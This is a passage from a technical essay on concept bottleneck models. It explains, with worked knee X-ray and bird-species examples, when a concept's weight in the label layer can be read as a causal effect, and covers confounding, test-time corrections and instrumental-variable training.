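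| Model | Overwriting effect | Prediction effect | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurs named, narrowing missing, joint training at γ = 2 | 1.41 | 1.21 | 1 |
| Spurs named, unlabelled unit holds narrowing plus three times spurs | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Swelling named, read correctly from the image | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the first row, a new spur raises the leaky unit by only 0.85, and 1.41 times 0.85 is 1.21. In the second, the spur lowers the output by 1 through its own unit and raises it by 3 through the unlabelled one. In the third, inducing swelling changes the model's output exactly as the weight predicts but doesn't change the patient's arthritis.

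### Measuring the prediction effect

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) defined the prediction effect for image classifiers in general. For a yes-or-no concept, it is the classifier's average output when someone makes the concept present, minus the average when someone makes it absent. In the paper's causal model, the concepts produce the image, and the classifier's output depends on the concepts only through the image.

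Goyal and colleagues first measured a concept's causal effect on a network's output using images they controlled completely. They trained a network to distinguish horizontal bars from vertical ones, using data in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. They then switched the colour of each test bar, changed nothing else, and averaged the changes in output. The average was zero because the network had learned to ignore colour. TCAV, an explanation method based on correlation, gave colour a score of 1.0 for the same network.

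Photographs and X-rays are harder to change in this way, so the researchers trained a generative network to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept. They warn that such a network can pick up correlations from its training data and, for example, add cars when used to add bicycles. A network trained on knee X-rays might narrow the joint space whenever it adds a spur, and the measured effect of the spur would then include part of the effect of the narrowing.

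Their definition also assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay the same. This assumption fails for mutually exclusive concepts, since a wing cannot turn black and remain brown.

### Correcting concepts at test time

Koh and colleagues' main experiments used overwriting. In test-time intervention, an expert replaces a wrong concept value with the right one, and the label stage recomputes its prediction. The researchers simulated the expert using the test images' recorded concept values.

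On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted scores with recorded ones, in an order chosen on validation data. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the root mean square error in the grade from over 0.4 to 0.3. Most recorded scores came from a single radiologist, whereas the grade was a consensus. They took this as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but said careful studies with people would have to confirm it.

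With all ten findings corrected, the independently trained model was the most accurate, as expected, because its label stage had learned from recorded scores. A joint model with γ = 0.01 became slightly less accurate after correction because its units no longer matched their concepts closely enough.

The bird models required a different procedure because their label layer receives logits. The researchers set an attribute's logit to its 95th percentile in the training data if the attribute was present, and to its 5th percentile if it was absent. The species score therefore changes by the weight times the difference between the new and old logits, so the same correction can change the score much more for one photograph than for another.

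Each simulated answer corrected a whole group of attributes, such as all the wing colours, if that part of the bird was visible. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several groups, chosen in random order, had been corrected. The researchers call the results optimistic because the simulated expert never makes mistakes and all birds of a species share the same attributes. A joint model that passed probabilities to the label layer responded better to corrections than one that passed logits, but its error before any correction was higher, at 22.4% compared with 19.9%.

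These gains are not evidence of a label effect, and Koh and colleagues do not present them as such. They state that they intervene on the predicted value within the model, "not on that concept in reality", and that concepts need not cause the label. In the swelling model, the label effect of swelling is zero, but correcting the swelling scores can still improve predictions. If the scores have independent errors with variance v, replacing them with true scores lowers the mean squared error in severity by 0.25v.

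### Letting a correction change other concepts

In an ordinary CBM, correcting one concept does not change the predictions for the others. This wastes information when concepts are correlated. As *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out, the user may have to correct each related concept separately.

Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a yellow warbler as their example. Once the user has confirmed that the bird's main colour is yellow, a yellow crown should also become more likely. Their model (SCBM) predicts a joint normal distribution over the concept logits, with means μ and covariances Σ. If the user's correction moves logit k to $\eta_k'$, the mean of every other logit j becomes

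$$\bar\mu_j=\mu_j+\frac{\Sigma_{jk}}{\Sigma_{kk}}\,(\eta_k'-\mu_k).$$

Suppose the covariance ratio is 0.6 and the correction raises the logit for a yellow main colour by 2. The mean logit for a yellow crown then rises by 1.2. If the mean logit was 0 before, this roughly corresponds to the probability rising from 50% to 77%.

The formula needs a sensible value for the corrected logit. The percentile rule can fail because a predicted logit may already exceed the 95th percentile, and lowering it to that percentile would push the related concepts in the wrong direction. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead choose the value that makes the user's answer most likely, within a 99% confidence region around the prediction, and allow the logit to move only towards that answer.

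Before any correction, the SCBM with a separate covariance matrix for each image identified 69.9% of the birds, compared with 67.7% for an ordinary CBM with hard concept values. When the researchers corrected concepts, starting with the most uncertain, the SCBM's accuracy rose faster on synthetic data, birds and CIFAR-10. Its advantage was clearest when they corrected only a few concepts. An older model, which predicts each concept from the image and the preceding concepts, matched or overtook the SCBM only when nearly all the concepts were correct, and it took about 15 times as long to make predictions.

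The SCBM still has a linear label layer, but its response to a correction includes both the corrected concept's weight and the weights of related concepts multiplied by the changes in their values. These changes follow correlations, which have no causal direction, so correcting the crown colour also updates the main colour. As with a residual that responds to corrections, this response is suitable for correcting a misreading but does not predict the result of an operation.

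### Corrections that follow a causal graph

Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, spread corrections through a causal graph instead. Their example is that knowing a patient smokes should make lung cancer more likely. The method requires someone to supply the graph, and it assumes that no unobserved variable affects several of the concepts or the label, and that the concepts contain everything in the image that is relevant to the label. (Other methods learn the graph from data.)

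Their model combines two predictions of the concepts. An image network supplies the first, with the corrected value filled in, but it does not adjust the other concepts. The second comes from a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that computes exact probabilities from the causal graph. The circuit accounts for the correction's consequences but ignores the image. The combined probability of a list of concept values c is

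$$q(c)\ \propto\ P_{\text{image}}(c)^{1-\alpha}\,P_{\text{graph}}(c)^{\alpha},$$

where α sets the influence of the graph. Suppose a radiologist confirms that a knee has spurs, and only narrowing remains uncertain. If the image network gives narrowing a probability of 20% and the graph gives it 60%, the combined probability is 38% at α = 0.5 and 56% at α = 0.9. The circuit also computes the label probabilities from the concepts, so the model has no concept weights.

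Chen and Zhao compared the new model with five others. All performed about equally well on familiar kinds of images, but their results differed when the researchers turned the test images upside down. This reduced concept accuracy from over 92% to below 20% on pairs of handwritten digits. The new model led the next-best one by 23% on the digits after one correction, and by 24% on photographs of faces with five attributes after two corrections.

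The digit result depends heavily on how Chen and Zhao made the data. In 80% of pairs, the second digit is the first plus one, with 0 following 9. Turning the images upside down does not change this rule, so once the expert supplies the first digit, the graph alone can predict the second with 80% accuracy. On the upside-down images, accuracy kept rising as α increased to 1, where the model ignores the image network's predictions for all uncorrected concepts. On normal images, the best value of α was 0.3.

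The experiments also cannot show that the causal direction of the graph mattered, because Chen and Zhao corrected concepts from the top of the graph downwards. In that order, setting a concept and learning its value lead to the same prediction. The graph's joint probability is a product with one factor for each concept given its direct causes. Setting some concepts removes their factors, while learning their values divides the joint probability by the probability of those values. That probability equals the product of the removed factors if the corrected concepts include all their direct and indirect causes, as they do when corrected from the top down.

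The two operations differ when someone corrects an effect before its cause. Learning that a patient has lung cancer raises the probability that they smoke, but giving someone lung cancer would not make them a smoker. A correction only provides information, so a model that treats it as an intervention would fail to raise its estimate that the patient smokes.

### Stating what one weight measures

The word "intervention" can thus mean a change to a number, a new piece of information or a change to a patient. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers should avoid such ambiguity by specifying the estimand (the quantity that would answer the question), the intervention class (the manipulations the claim concerns) and the equivalence class (all the hypotheses that fit the available evidence equally well).

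Their position paper, which is about language models, draws on Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung concerns associations, the middle rung the effects of interventions, and the top rung what would have happened in a particular case under a different intervention. Evidence can fail to establish a claim because it belongs to a lower rung than the claim, or because it is on the right rung but fits several answers.

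In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They treat this as a problem of wording and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable. Language models classified the claims, and the proportion is uncertain because it ranged from 34% to 66% when seven models repeated the task with the same instructions. The classification rules also place the verb "encodes" on the top rung, whereas Joshi and colleagues' checklist for researchers places it on the lowest.

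Their three requirements are still useful for a single weight. The table applies them to a weight of 2 on bone spurs.

| Reading | Estimand | Intervention class | Equivalence class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting effect | Change in predicted severity when the spurs unit rises by 1 and the other units stay fixed | Replacing bottleneck values | A single value, for a given trained model |
| Prediction effect | Average change in predicted severity when spurs grow by one unit and the model receives the new X-ray | Changing the knee, or editing the X-ray to match | All the ways in which the growth might alter the X-ray, given what is known |
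| Label effect | Average change in true severity when spurs grow by one unit | Changing the knee | All causal structures that would produce the same X-rays, concept labels and grades |

Only the overwriting effect can be read directly from the label layer. Because the layer is a known formula, we can also use it to calculate what the model would have predicted in a particular case if a concept's value had been different. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that would not have predicted severe arthritis if it had not judged the joint space too narrow. Anyone can check this by changing that value and recomputing the output, but the result describes the model, not the patient.

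A claim that the *data* give spurs a weight of 2 has a larger equivalence class, the fibre. In the model with an unlabelled unit, the fibre also contains parameter settings in which that weight is −1.

Even a fully labelled model is compatible with several values of the label effect. In the earlier example with correlated findings, the total effect of spurs was 2.6 or 2, depending on which finding causes the other. Choosing between such values requires an experiment or causal assumptions.

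Researchers following the checklist also report how they tested a claim's robustness and where the claim applies. For the weight on spurs, they would state which other units stay fixed, whether the unit holds a score or a logit, how much the weight varied between training runs, and which patients supplied the X-rays.

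## When a concept weight equals the concept's effect on the label

A concept weight can equal the label effect, the change in the true label when the concept changes in the world, only if the data were generated in a suitable way. This section assumes that the weights are the coefficients from a regression of the label on the true concept values, with unlimited data. Independent training gives such weights, but joint training may distort them when the concept set is incomplete. The remaining question is when a regression coefficient is a causal effect, which the geneticist Sewall Wright began to study with diagrams in 1921.

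### Causal graphs and the conditions for a direct effect

A structural equation describes how a variable gets its value. Read structurally, $y = 2c_1 + c_2 + \text{noise}$ means that the two findings affect severity, not the reverse, so rearranging the equation doesn't show what causes $c_1$. In *Linear Models*, Pearl (2013) interprets the 2 as the change in $y$ when someone raises $c_1$ by one unit and holds all other variables constant. In a causal graph, each variable has an incoming arrow from every variable on the right-hand side of its equation.

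Four terms describe how two variables in such a graph can be connected:

- A *path* is a chain of arrows between them, whichever way the arrows point.
- A *mediator* is a variable in the middle of a path whose arrows all point from the concept towards the label.
- A *back-door path* starts with an arrow into the concept, as in $c \leftarrow u \rightarrow y$, where u causes both.
- A *collider* is a variable at which two arrows on a path meet, such as $c_2$ in $c_1 \rightarrow c_2 \leftarrow u$.

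Including a variable in the regression blocks every path through it on which it is not a collider. A path through a collider produces correlation only if the regression includes the collider or one of its effects.

For a weight to equal the concept's direct effect, five conditions should hold. The concepts precede the label, so the label affects none of them. No unmeasured common cause biases the comparison. The other concepts in the layer are the right ones to hold fixed. The label is a weighted sum of the concepts. The recorded values measure the concepts well.

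For linear models, the first three conditions reduce to one check on the graph. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing a Linear Causal Interpretation* (Shimokawa, 2025) proves that all coefficients of a regression are causal effects if every collider-free back-door path from any concept to the label passes through another concept in the regression. When the check fails, at least one coefficient is wrong, except by numerical coincidence. The causal effect here is the direct effect, which is the part that does not pass through other named concepts. Because "direct" is relative to the concept list, this effect may still pass through unnamed mediators.

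The condition on the form of the model can fail on its own. Suppose severity rises by 3 only when a knee has both of two yes-or-no findings. If the findings are independent and each occurs in half of all knees, both weights are 1.5, although adding the first finding raises severity by 3 or not at all, depending on whether the second is present. The weight on the first finding is its average effect in a particular group of patients, so it falls to 0.3 if the second finding occurs in only 10% of knees.

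### A hidden cause of one concept

Suppose bone spurs ($c_1$) and an unrecorded inflammation (u) both cause swelling ($c_2$) and pain (y), and swelling itself does not hurt:

$$c_2 = c_1 + u, \qquad y = c_1 + u + \text{noise}.$$

Spurs and inflammation are independent, each with variance 1. The direct effects on pain are 1 for spurs and 0 for swelling. But $c_1 + u$ is exactly $c_2$, so $y = c_2 + \text{noise}$, and the regression weights are 0 for spurs and 1 for swelling.

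The two concepts are linearly independent, so the weights are unique, and no other function of the concepts predicts pain better. If inflammation had an effect of 2 on pain, the weights would be (−1, 2), and spurs would appear to relieve pain.

The check on the graph fails because of the path $c_2 \leftarrow u \rightarrow y$, which contains no other named concept. The wrong weight on spurs is more surprising, since spurs and pain have no hidden common cause and a regression on spurs alone gives the correct value of 1. Including swelling in the regression causes the error. Among equally swollen knees, those with more spurs have less inflammation, and in this example the effects of these two differences on pain cancel.

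The same data could also come from a different graph, in which spurs cause swelling, swelling causes pain, and u is the remaining variation in swelling, which affects pain only through swelling. Then $c_2 = c_1 + u$ and $y = c_2 + \text{noise}$, so the measured variables have the same distribution as before, but (0, 1) are now the true direct effects. A drug that reduces swelling without treating inflammation would relieve pain under this graph but not under the first. A doctor could not determine which graph applies from any amount of data on spurs, swelling and pain.

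### A concept that acts through another concept

Now suppose that spurs cause joint-space narrowing, that both raise severity, and that there are no hidden common causes:

$$c_2 = 0.5\,c_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad y = c_1 + 2c_2 + \text{noise}.$$

This graph passes the check because its only back-door path, $c_2 \leftarrow c_1 \rightarrow y$, runs through a named concept. The weights (1, 2) equal the concepts' direct effects on the label.

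The total effect of spurs is 1 + 0.5·2 = 2, because one more unit of spur also adds half a unit of narrowing. A surgeon who could prevent one unit of either spurs or narrowing would therefore lower severity by 2 in both cases, but a reader who compared the weights would conclude that narrowing matters twice as much. If the designers had left narrowing off the concept list, the weight on spurs would have been 2. Both weights are right, since 1 is the effect of spurs with narrowing held fixed and 2 is their total effect.

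A named concept may also be only a sign of the mediator. Suppose spurs damage the cartilage, and cartilage damage causes both severity and a narrow joint space. The concept list contains spurs and narrowing but not the damage. Let every variable have variance 1 and every arrow a coefficient of 0.8. The effect of spurs on severity is then 0.8·0.8 = 0.64, and narrowing has no effect. With path coefficients α from spurs to damage, β from damage to severity and γ from damage to narrowing, Pearl gives the coefficient on spurs as

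$$\alpha\beta\,\frac{1-\gamma^2}{1-\alpha^2\gamma^2},$$

which is 0.39 here. The weight on narrowing is also 0.39. Neither number is a direct or a total effect of anything. Shimokawa points out that analysts easily overlook this structure, because narrowing is not a collider and lies on no path from spurs to severity.

### Concepts that the label causes

The swelling example in which swelling is only a symptom had a single concept. With two symptoms, the weights also depend on how clearly each one shows the disease. Let severity have variance 1, and let

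$$c_1 = y + e_1, \qquad c_2 = y + e_2,$$

where the independent errors have variances 1 and 4. One more unit of severity adds one unit to each symptom, and changing a symptom does nothing to severity. The best linear prediction of severity gives each symptom a weight proportional to one divided by its error variance:

$$a_1=\frac{1}{1+1+\frac14}\approx 0.44,\qquad a_2=\frac{\frac14}{1+1+\frac14}\approx 0.11 .$$

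The first symptom has a larger weight only because it is a less noisy sign of severity. If the variance of $e_2$ fell from 4 to 1, both weights would become 0.33, but the causal effects would remain zero.

A linear layer can legitimately use a symptom to predict a label, but reading the symptom's weight as an effect on the label adds a causal assumption. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores et al., 2025) gives the example of a lung cancer model with the concepts "smoker" and "cough". Someone who reads both weights causally might think that suppressing the cough would lower the risk of cancer. The paper attributes this mistake to the architecture, which it describes as treating every concept as a direct cause of the label. That overstates the architecture's role, since the causal assumption comes from how someone interprets the weight.

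Mixing causes and symptoms in one layer also spoils the weights on the causes. Let spurs have variance 1 and cause severity, and let severity cause swelling:

$$y = c_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad c_2 = y + \text{noise},$$

with variance 1 for both noises. The weights are (0.5, 0.5), while the direct effects are (1, 0). Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, class an effect of the outcome as a "bad control", a variable whose inclusion creates bias. They note one exception: if the cause has no effect at all in such a graph, its coefficient is still zero.

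If spurs also caused swelling directly, so that $c_2 = y + 3c_1 + \text{noise}$, the weights would be (−1, 0.5). The negative weight on spurs would make them appear to protect the knee, even though they damage it. Pearl analyses the same kind of reversal in a dispute about pay discrimination. Even if being male raises both qualifications and pay, a regression of qualifications on sex and pay can give being male a negative coefficient.

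### A correlated concept that is missing

Suppose severity depends on the named concepts with direct effects β, and on one unnamed finding z with effect δ. Let π be the list of coefficients from regressing z on the named concepts. The weights then follow the same formula as in a partial CBM whose unlabelled units are uncorrelated with the named concepts:

$$a_k=\beta_k+\delta\,\pi_k,\qquad \pi=\Sigma^{-1}\operatorname{Cov}(c,z),$$

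where Σ is the covariance matrix of the named concepts. With a single concept, the additional term is δ·Cov(c, z)/Var(c). If spurs have a direct effect of 1, the missing finding has an effect of 3, and the two have variance 1 and a correlation of −0.6, the weight on spurs is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8.

Only the named concepts with a nonzero $\pi_k$ are affected, those that help to predict z when the others are fixed. The additional term is part of the direct effect, as defined by the concept list, if spurs cause z, but it is bias if z causes spurs or something else causes both.

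When the label is a class, leaving out a finding can change the weights even if that finding is independent of every named concept. In the earlier example with a severe knee as the label, leaving out such a finding reduced a weight from 2 to 0.41.

Designers might hope to solve the problem by naming more concepts. This works if the new concept is the missing common cause, but other additions can make the bias worse. Suppose

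$$c_1 = c_2 + u, \qquad y = c_1 + u + \text{noise},$$

where $c_2$ and the hidden u are independent with variance 1. With $c_1$ alone in the layer, its weight is 1.5, while its effect is 1. Adding $c_2$ allows the regression to work out u exactly, as $c_1 - c_2$, and the weights become (2, −1). The error in the first weight has doubled, and a concept with no direct effect has acquired a negative weight. Cinelli and colleagues call this bias amplification. The larger model also predicts better, so a designer who selects concepts by accuracy would add $c_2$.

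We cannot compute δ or π for a finding that was never recorded, but we can calculate how large their product would have to be to overturn a conclusion. For a concept with no effect to have a weight of 2, the product must equal 2. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) develops this kind of calculation into a method that handles several missing causes and lets experts set plausible limits on their strength.

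### The Table 2 fallacy

In many epidemiology papers, Table 2 lists the coefficients of one regression, for the exposure under study and for every variable the researchers adjusted for. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) named the mistake of interpreting all these coefficients as the same kind of causal effect.

They use a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke, adjusted for smoking and age. In their graph, age affects smoking, HIV and stroke, smoking affects HIV and stroke, and HIV affects stroke. The coefficient on HIV is its total effect on stroke. The coefficient on smoking leaves out the effect smoking has through HIV, and the coefficient on age leaves out the effect age has through smoking or HIV.

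They then add an unmeasured cause of both smoking and stroke. The coefficient on HIV stays valid, because adjusting for smoking and age blocks the new back-door path. The coefficient on smoking becomes confounded, and so does the coefficient on age, because smoking is a collider on the path from age through smoking and the unmeasured cause to stroke.

A linear version with invented numbers shows how far apart the readings can be. Let A, S and H stand for age, smoking and HIV, and U for the unmeasured cause:

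$$S=A+U+e_S,\qquad H=A+S+e_H,\qquad y=A+S+H+kU+\text{noise}.$$

The variables A, U, $e_S$ and $e_H$ are independent and have variance 1. The best prediction of U from the three measured variables is (S − A)/2, so the weights are 1 − k/2 for age, 1 + k/2 for smoking and 1 for HIV.

| Variable | Total effect | Direct effect | Weight if k = 0 | Weight if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
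| Smoking | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Age | 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Age has the largest total effect, but its weight is negative at k = 4. The regression is still the right one for HIV in both columns.

*Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* attributes the Table 2 fallacy to a single model applying the same adjustments to every variable in it. According to DAGitty's tutorial *The Table 2 Fallacy*, usually at most one coefficient in a regression can be interpreted as a total effect. An exception occurs when the variables do not affect one another and share no hidden causes with the outcome, because their direct and total effects are then the same. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, goes further and says the coefficients of the adjustment variables are not worth reporting.

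The label layer of a CBM is like the regression in an epidemiology paper's Table 2, but without a main exposure. An epidemiologist chooses covariates to adjust the main exposure's coefficient, whereas CBM designers choose concepts because they predict the label or because people have names for them, which gives no particular weight the right adjustment set. Each of the 186 weights in the polyp classifier would need a separate argument that it equals the concept's effect on the label.

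Westreich and Greenland recommend saying which coefficients are direct effects and which are total effects, and fitting a separate model for each total effect of interest. A researcher with recorded concepts can fit these models outside the CBM. In the example where spurs cause narrowing, regressing severity on spurs alone gives the total effect of 2.

### How the bird attributes got their values

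In the bird dataset, the direction runs from label to concept by construction. The original collection has 312 yes-or-no attributes for each photograph. A single crowdworker without expertise in birds made each annotation, and some of the options are hard to tell apart, such as a red belly and a rufous (reddish-brown) one.

Koh and colleagues reduced this noise by majority vote within each species. If annotators marked more than half of the crows in the data as having black wings, every crow received the label "black wings". They then kept only the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species after the vote. The resulting labels don't reflect differences between males and females, between young and adult birds, or between photographs where a part is visible and those where it is hidden.

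An attribute label in the processed data is therefore a function of the species. Bleaching a crow's wings would not change its species, so the label effect of wing colour on the bird's species is zero, like that of the other attributes. If a person had named the species from the photograph, bleached wings might change the recorded name. But that would be an effect of the wings visible in that photograph, whereas the processed attribute is a vote that also includes other photographs.

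For class labels, one can calculate the weights that reversed causation produces. Suppose species i has attribute k with probability $p_{ik}$, and the attributes are independent within a species. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds between species i and j are then exactly linear in the attributes, with

$$a_{ik}-a_{jk}=\log\frac{p_{ik}\,(1-p_{jk})}{p_{jk}\,(1-p_{ik})} .$$

If 90% of crows and 10% of gulls have black wings, the difference in log odds is log 81, or about 4.4. This difference measures how well the attribute distinguishes the two species. The majority vote changes the percentages to 100 and 0, for which the formula has no finite value. This perfect separation lets the weights in the bird task grow without limit.

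*Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) also draws the arrows from species to attributes and from attributes to image, but adds a hidden variable that affects both the attributes and the image. As evidence, Bahadori and Heckerman predicted each of the 312 original attributes from the image and, separately, from the species. The image predicted 112 of them better (not necessarily the 112 that survived the vote). The annotations must therefore contain something beyond the species, which could be noise, real variation between individual birds, or features of the scene that influenced the annotators. The comparison does not test the direction of the arrows, which the paper assumes.

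### X-ray findings and the arthritis grade

A causal reading is more plausible for the knees, provided the label is the grade and not the disease. Koh and colleagues state that radiologists use the findings directly when they assess the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. A larger spur may lead a radiologist to assign a higher grade, but the grade cannot enlarge the spur, so in that respect the concepts precede the label.

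Some of the recorded findings, however, may not have influenced the grade. At least two readers graded each X-ray, and they or a third reader settled important disagreements. Two readers also scored the narrowing, but a single reader scored each of the other findings, including spurs. If that reader did not also grade the X-ray, the recorded spurs score had no influence on the grade. The score is then a separate judgment of the spurs that the graders saw, with its own errors.

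For some participants, the grade determined the concept values. The Osteoarthritis Initiative scored the findings other than narrowing only in people who had a grade of at least 2 in either knee at some visit. The processed data contain zeros for these findings in everyone else, whether or not their knees had small spurs.

Recording unscored findings as zero can inflate a concept's weight. Suppose 30 of 100 low-grade knees and 80 of 100 high-grade knees have spurs. The share of high grades is 73% among knees with spurs and 22% among those without, so a linear regression gives spurs a weight of 0.51. Now suppose all the low-grade knees belong to people whose findings nobody scored, so their spurs are recorded as zero. The shares become 100% and 17%, and the weight rises to 0.83. The real bias is probably smaller, because many low-grade knees belong to people who did qualify for scoring. Merging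 the two lowest grades, as Koh and colleagues did, does not remove the bias.

The researchers also dropped eight of the 18 scored findings because each was absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays. These included cysts, wearing away of the bone and calcification, although the paper's main text lists calcification among the concepts. Omitting such rare findings may add little to the average bias, but it could matter for the most severely affected knees, where they are most likely to occur.

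None of this supports interpreting the weights as effects on the disease itself. Damage inside the joint, which no concept records, plausibly causes both spurs and narrowing. A weight of 2 on spurs could then accurately describe how radiologists grade without showing whether removing a spur would slow the arthritis.

### Randomized concepts

A researcher can ensure that the concept weights can be read causally by setting the concepts at random. In Chen and Pearl's *Graphical Tools for Linear Structural Equation Modeling*, an intervention on a variable replaces its structural equation with the chosen value. This removes every arrow into the variable, and therefore all its back-door paths. If the researcher sets every concept this way, independently of the other concepts and of everything else, the graph will always pass the check.

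For example, a researcher could produce artificial knee X-rays with randomly chosen amounts of spur and narrowing, and ask radiologists who do not know those amounts to grade them. If the model uses the assigned amounts as concept labels and independent training, the weights of a linear label layer estimate the concepts' direct effects on the grades. The table applies random assignment to the examples above without changing the label equation.

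| Example | Weights in the original data | Weights with both concepts randomized |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause of swelling and pain | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Spurs cause narrowing | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Two symptoms of severity | (0.44, 0.11) | (0, 0) |
| Added concept that amplifies bias | (2, −1) | (1, 0) |

Randomizing one concept is not enough to make its weight equal its effect if the layer also contains concepts it affects. In the hidden-cause example, spurs are independent of every other cause of pain, as they would be if randomized, yet their weight is 0 instead of 1. The researcher must either randomize swelling too or leave it out of the regression. Leaving it out gives the total effect of spurs.

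Random assignment also makes the concepts uncorrelated, which makes the weights more precise in a finite sample. It does not correct a model that has the wrong form. If two findings raise the grade only in combination, the weight on one is now an average of real effects, but it still depends on how often the researcher included the other. For mutually exclusive concepts, such as wing colours, the experiment can still only compare the options with each other.

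The experiment with artificial X-rays measures an effect on grading. Measuring an effect on the arthritis would require changing the knees, for instance by randomly choosing which patients have a spur removed. Even then, the trial would estimate the effect of the surgery as a whole, which might alter the joint in other ways besides removing the spur.

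## Methods that estimate or impose causal structure among concepts

Researchers can rarely randomize concepts, so several methods try to get closer to causal effects using existing data. Some use one variable to remove hidden influences from another, some predict each concept from its causes in a graph, and some try to recover the causal variables behind an image.

### Sequential training as two-stage least squares

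An instrument is a variable that is correlated with a suspected cause but connected to the outcome only through that cause. The usual method, as Bahadori and Heckerman explain, is two-stage least squares, which regresses the cause on the instrument and then regresses the outcome on the predicted cause. If the instrument is independent of the hidden common cause, so is the prediction.

A linear CBM under sequential training performs exactly these two regressions, with the inputs as instruments. Its first stage regresses the recorded concepts on x, and its second regresses y on the predictions $\hat c$. Independent training is an ordinary regression of y on c. To compare them, let A stand for the true direct effects and write $y = Ac + w$, where w contains everything else that affects the label. With unlimited data and all variables centred on zero, the weights are

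$$A_{\text{ind}}=A+E[wc^\top]\,E[cc^\top]^{-1},\qquad A_{\text{seq}}=A+E[w\hat c^\top]\,E[\hat c\hat c^\top]^{-1}.$$

The second formula holds because the first-stage error $c-\hat c$ is uncorrelated with $\hat c$. It also requires $\hat c$ to vary in all K directions, which is a version of the rank condition on B. Independent training is correct when w is uncorrelated with the concepts, and sequential training is correct when w is uncorrelated with the inputs.

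Let c be the amount of bone spur, u an unrecorded inflammation that affects both spurs and severity, and x an input that affects only spurs:

$$c=x+u,\qquad y=2c+2u+\text{noise}.$$

If x and u are independent and each has variance 1, independent training gives a weight of 6/2 = 3. Sequential training divides the covariance of x and y by that of x and c, which gives 2/1 = 2, the true effect. Sequential training recovers the true effect here because x is unrelated to inflammation. If x and inflammation have a covariance of 0.5, sequential training gives 4/1.5, or about 2.67, and independent training still gives 3.

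Joint training also gives 2 in the first case, for any positive γ, because with one input and one concept the model can fit both regressions perfectly. With more inputs than concepts, different inputs can imply different weights. If a second input of the same kind also raises severity directly, so that $c=x_1+x_2+u$ and $y=2c+x_2+2u+\text{noise}$, the first input alone implies a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 3. Sequential training then gives 2.5, and joint training gives between 2.5 and 2.6, depending on γ.

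In a linear model, such a disagreement suggests that some input affects the label by another route or is related to a hidden cause. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all the inputs could be biased by the same amount.

### Errors in the recorded concepts

The same two regressions can correct for measurement error. Suppose the input shows the true concept x, which has an effect of 2, and an annotator records it with independent errors:

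$$c=x+e,\qquad y=2x+\text{noise},$$

where x and e have variance 1. Independent training gives 2/2 = 1, because half of the variation in the recorded concept is error and has no relation to severity. Sequential training gives 2/1 = 2, because the first stage averages the errors away. Hayashi and Sawada's joint density describes this situation.

Comparing the two weights does not show which problem is present or whether either weight is right. Hidden inflammation made the independent weight too large, and annotation errors made it too small. But a hidden cause with opposite effects on spurs and severity would also make it too small.

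Yes-or-no concepts need more caution because their errors cannot be independent of the truth. A present attribute can only be mislabeled as absent, and an absent one as present. Suppose a concept is present in half of all images and has an effect of 1, and annotators mislabel it at random 20% of the time. Independent training then gives a weight of 0.6, and sequential training overcorrects to 1.67, the value found earlier for this error rate.

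Sequential training also does not remove annotation errors whose cause is visible in the image. If a shadow of variance 1 makes annotators record more spur, an image network can predict both the shadow's contribution and the spur's. The predicted concept then equals the recorded one, and both schemes give a weight of 1 instead of 2.

### Why pixels are rarely valid instruments

A randomly assigned drug that acts only on bone growth could be a valid instrument for bone spurs. Unlike the drug assignment, a pixel in an X-ray depends on the knee, so whatever enlarged the spur, including inflammation, also affects the pixel.

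Suppose $c=z+u$, where z is a harmless cause of spurs, and the pixel is $x=c+\text{noise}$. The equation for severity is the same as before. The covariance of x with severity is 6 and its covariance with spurs is 2, so sequential training gives 3, the same as independent training. If inflammation also directly affects the pixel, so that $x=c+u+\text{noise}$, sequential training gives 10/3, which is worse than independent training.

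| Data | True effect | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input unrelated to the hidden cause | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Input and hidden cause have covariance 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 2.67 |
| Recorded concept contains random error | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Concept produces the pixel | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept and hidden cause produce the pixel | 2 | 3 | 3.33 |

A more accurate image network does not help remove confounding. If it predicts the recorded spurs perfectly, the two schemes fit the label layer to the same values. Two-stage least squares removes confounding only by discarding the variation in the concept that is related to the hidden cause, whereas a concept predictor is trained to reproduce as much of the variation as it can.

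Overfitting can also cancel the correction, even when the inputs are valid instruments. A large network may memorize the recorded concepts of its training examples, and its predictions for them then contain the same errors and hidden influences as the records. Fitting the label layer to predictions for examples not used to train the concept stage avoids this.

### Using the label as an instrument

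Bahadori and Heckerman reverse the roles, using their graph from label to concepts to image. Let u be its hidden variable, such as the setting of a photograph, and let d be the concepts without the influence of u. They assume

$$\begin{aligned}d&=f_1(y)+\varepsilon_d,\\ c&=d+h(u),\\ x&=f_2(u,d)+f_3(y)+\varepsilon_x .\end{aligned}$$

The term $f_3(y)$ allows the image to show aspects of the label that the concepts omit. The hidden variable is independent of the label, so the label can serve as an instrument for the relationship between concepts and image. The method has four steps:

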